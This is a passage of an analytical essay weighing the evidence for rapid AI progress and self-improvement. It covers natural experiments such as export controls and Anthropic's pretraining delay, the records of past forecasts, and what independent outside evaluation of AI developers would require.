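The tasks also have to be unfamiliar to the model. Sarma and colleagues admit that nobody has solved the problem of telling real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between training examples. Keeping the tasks secret helps, but a developer can still train on the same general kind of task. An outsider would need to see a description of the training data to know how unfamiliar the tasks were.

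Three language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the RAND report, while people directed, checked and revised it. Its facts are therefore worth checking at their sources. For example, one chapter puts models "well below expert level" on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which seems inconsistent with another chapter's scores of roughly 85 and 70 percent for two models. The proposed test of scaling doesn't depend on these details.

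### Three natural experiments

Since companies rarely run such tests on themselves, researchers can look for natural experiments, which are events that change a possible cause without anyone planning a study. An ideal one might be a fire that destroyed half of one company's chips but did not affect its staff, methods or funding, whereas the real candidates change several things at once.

**Export controls.** The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. If compute matters, Chinese models should lag behind American ones, and they do. In the essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, one would expect a lag of about that length if Chinese laboratories had a tenth to a third as much effective compute as American ones. The lag is surprisingly short if they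 had much less.

But chips aren't the only difference. A commenter on *How did Leopold do?*, an evaluation of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, has the impression that Chinese spending on AI is tiny compared with American spending, and says that the Chinese government has itself delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. This is weak evidence, but if the commenter is right, the controls caused only part of the shortage. Low spending would also widen the gap for reasons unrelated to chips, because it buys fewer researchers and less data.

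Chinese developers can narrow the gap with American models by learning from American papers and from those models' answers, and the chip shortage gives them a strong reason to find efficient methods. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't show how much compute matters. Researchers would learn more by comparing Chinese laboratories that had similar staff and methods but different supplies of chips.

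Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model looks like a cleaner test because it affects one company and one stage of training, but its effect would still be hard to isolate. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment. If the next model falls behind, the cause could be the delay or the loss of those people. Anthropic can also use the chips for other experiments during the delay, which might make the eventual model better.

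The six-week delay is probably too short to measure. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, stopping all progress for six weeks would leave the horizon about 23 percent shorter than it would have been, for example 21 hours instead of 27. The uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model is much larger than that difference. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and commercially it may be.

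Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that this shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the delay is short because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The estimate comes from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to automate its own development. It shows what follows if the forecasting model is right, so it can't be evidence that the model is right.

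A longer stop would be easier to detect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible for safety reasons. By the same arithmetic, six months without progress would leave the horizon about a third as long as expected. But a general pause would stop training, hiring and the search for new ideas at the same time, so we would learn very little about which of them mattered.

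**The fall in AI shares.** The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. The fall is a tempting test of the commercial story because it shook investors' confidence before it affected what any model could do. If that confidence helps fund progress, a lasting loss of it should eventually slow progress.

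The word "eventually" makes the claim hard to test, because lower share prices must first make money harder to raise, then reduce chip orders, then reduce the compute available for training. Anthropic orders compute a year or two ahead, so the models of early 2027 will mostly depend on decisions made before share prices fell. Rapid progress next spring would therefore fit both views, and a slowdown would probably have some other cause.

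Investors may also have been right to worry about something other than the technology. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) mentioned fears about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. New limits on construction could reduce compute even if investors still believed in AGI.

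Share prices are a poor measure of investors' faith in superintelligence. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of its plans to slow down. Investors who valued the company mainly for reaching superintelligence first might have been expected to sell. Investors may have liked the lower risk, or the price may have been recovering from its fall the week before.

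Comparing companies could still be useful in a year or two. If some had secured chips and money before the fall and others with similar methods had not, any difference in their later progress would be decent evidence of how spending affects progress.

### Who has forecast progress well

Forecasts that people wrote down years ago come closer to the risky predictions of the invented example. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including experts in the relevant subjects and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate prediction. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. That was their worst miss on AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists three more.

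| What AI achieved | Chance that superforecasters gave it | Chance that experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

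If the probabilities in each column are multiplied, the four results are about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the experts' advantage, because rapid improvement in language models explains all four results. For the Olympiad alone, the ratio is 3.7. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about everything.

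Across all 38 questions the organisers could score, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. This modestly supports extrapolating from trends, at least over about three years. Many of the questions weren't about AI, and some were about things that change slowly, for which extending a trend is almost certain to work.

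The best-known success on the other side is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story written before ChatGPT existed. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded its predictions for 2022 to 2024. The yearly figures add up to 35 predictions, of which 19 were fully right, 9 were partly right or unclear, and 7 were wrong. The share that were fully right fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. One person graded the predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so the totals are rough.

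Kokotajlo reviewed the essay with Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had foreseen that developers would shift from making models bigger to running them for longer in organised groups, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He had also expected a flood of AI propaganda, a faster end to the chip shortage, and agents that learned by playing games such as Diplomacy, but developers trained agents on mathematics, code and web research instead. He says he was lucky with some of the exact years.

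This record is impressive, though better on technology than on society. But many people published scenarios in 2021, and readers now remember one that held up. Kokotajlo's success is therefore weaker evidence for someone who discovered him because he was right than for someone who had chosen to follow him beforehand.

His next scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than has occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that rate, something the scenario expected after two years would take about three. Some forecasters were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, expecting the best score to approach 90 percent by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* put the actual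 score at around 80 percent.

In 2026, AI mostly progressed faster than forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at only 30 percent. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, and Williams recounts that a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The optimists deserve some credit, but the result was only 2.7 times as likely under their estimate as under the pessimists', and even the optimists had given AI until 2040.

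Cotra set herself a broader test in January 2026, giving five achievements an 80 percent chance of happening by the end of the year and five harder ones a 20 percent chance. If she judged the chances well, about five of the ten should happen. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports her scores in mid-August. AI had finished a Pokémon game and got full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad, probably made a passable visual novel, and arguably done mathematics worthy of a top journal. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted.

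### Missed dates and missed plateaus

Believers have a worse record on AGI itself than on benchmarks. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Sarma and colleagues write that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, though the data are limited. Some recent predictions will soon be tested. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) lists Elon Musk's date for AGI as the end of 2026, and Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Neither test is likely to be conclusive, because people already disagree about whether today's models are AGI.

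A missed date mostly counts against the forecaster's ability to judge timing. If the path is real but slow, AGI was still very unlikely by 2000, so the failure of Good's forecast hardly changes the odds that AGI will come. A long series of missed dates is a good reason to ignore the next one unless the forecaster has a better method than the last one did.

Critics, by contrast, have tended to announce limits too early. Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. People said much the same about pretraining in 2024, but Epoch AI now thinks a faster trend began that year, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. More recently, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a graph of pretraining loss over time, in which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity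 as a pacing proposal*, 2026) see a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so.

That graph is strong evidence against a plateau in pretraining at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about why the loss fell. Marcus's headline was wrong, but his deeper objection, that neural networks are unreliable at applying general rules, could still be right. Even so, a critic who has wrongly announced several times that scaling had hit a wall should lose credibility, just as a believer who has announced several dates for AGI should.

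The recent record favours the believers on abilities that tests can measure, as Williams concludes. But neither side has earned much trust in its predictions of when AGI will arrive or how quickly society will change.

### Why good forecasts of ability don't confirm superintelligence

An AI was likely to win an Olympiad gold medal whether AGI leads to superintelligence or AI levels off slightly above human ability. If the chance was 50 percent in both cases, the medal doesn't change their relative odds. Most of the forecasts that came true also don't help distinguish between the two. Kokotajlo's 2021 story, for example, ended in 2026, before any superintelligence.

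Success on the first link still raises the chance of the whole path. With the invented chances of 0.7 and 0.5 for the two links, good results that raised the first to 0.9 would raise the whole path from 0.35 to 0.45. More evidence of this kind could not raise it above 0.5, because the chance of the second link would stay the same.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run existential risk. This gives little reason to think that people who forecast benchmarks well also understand what comes after them. Cotra doesn't automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme milestones because smaller ones came early. She chose the smaller ones partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks like that suit AI.

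Evidence for the second link has to show AI causing faster improvement in AI, and a fast-improving model isn't enough. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example. On Anthropic's own index, it made about six months' worth of progress in two. Todd offered four explanations:

- The score was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute and couldn't keep increasing it so fast.
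- Models were learning general skills that carry over to longer and longer tasks.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

All four explanations predict a high score for Mythos, so the score can't show which is right. If it was a fluke or the result of a single large training run, later models should return to the old trend, while the other two explanations predict that the faster pace will last. Todd thought the fluke and the large training run most plausible, and said in advance that he would watch, among other things, whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

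The estimated acceleration also depended heavily on the choice of starting point. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) reports that Anthropic's growth rate rose by a factor of 1.86 if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. The article also calculates that monthly doubling from then on, which it describes as unlikely, would take time horizons past 11,000 hours by the end of the year. In November, public models reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, far short of that projection. But METR's later assessment, which covered more models, found a lasting acceleration of about twofold.

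Sarma and colleagues add that the share of AI research done by AI can be misleading. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may have to automate more of its work each year just to keep progressing at the same pace. A rise from 20 to 80 percent automation would then look like the start of an intelligence explosion, even though the models were improving no faster than before. It is more useful to measure how much progress a laboratory makes with a given amount of compute and human labour.

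### What independent evidence requires

Agreement between forecasters is much weaker evidence if they influence one another. Three forecasts that each double the odds multiply them by eight if the forecasters worked independently, but only by two if two of them relied on the third. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. They also find that small teams build the most influential forecasting models and that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. Heavy investment isn't independent confirmation either, because the companies making the boldest predictions are often the biggest spenders.

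The RAND report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Language models made by three of those organisations drafted this recommendation, which is slightly awkward. A developer can shape what its model writes about AI, even unintentionally, and a human editor may not notice a slant that runs through the whole text. Nothing in the report shows that this happened, but comparing it with a separate draft written by people would be a sensible check.

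Independent checks also require access to the evidence. When Mythos appeared, Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research, and that it had interviewed the people responsible. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's admission that this was the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly". The statement may well be true, but readers have no way to check it, and they would have had the same problem if Anthropic had credited AI instead.

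Outside reviewers are much more useful if they can accept a company's conclusion while rejecting its argument, rather than merely endorse its report. METR (2026) did this after seeing non-public material from Anthropic, which had concluded in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It found that Anthropic's published case didn't support the conclusion, and that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

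To settle the questions about scaling and self-improvement, evaluators would need to see a developer's unreleased models, failed training runs, descriptions of its training data, and records of how it used its chips and staff. They would have to record their predictions before looking at the results and keep their test tasks secret from the developer. They would also need funding from other sources and the right to publish findings the developer dislikes. A second team should then be able to repeat the work.

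Amodei's proposals for legislation would provide part of this. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists outside testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. Employees can see a great deal but usually can't publish it. If companies could still remove the figures on algorithmic progress, the evaluators might learn whether the path was real, but everyone else would have to take their word for it. As a compromise, a second group of evaluators could check the secret figures and publish only whether forecasts fixed in advance had come true.
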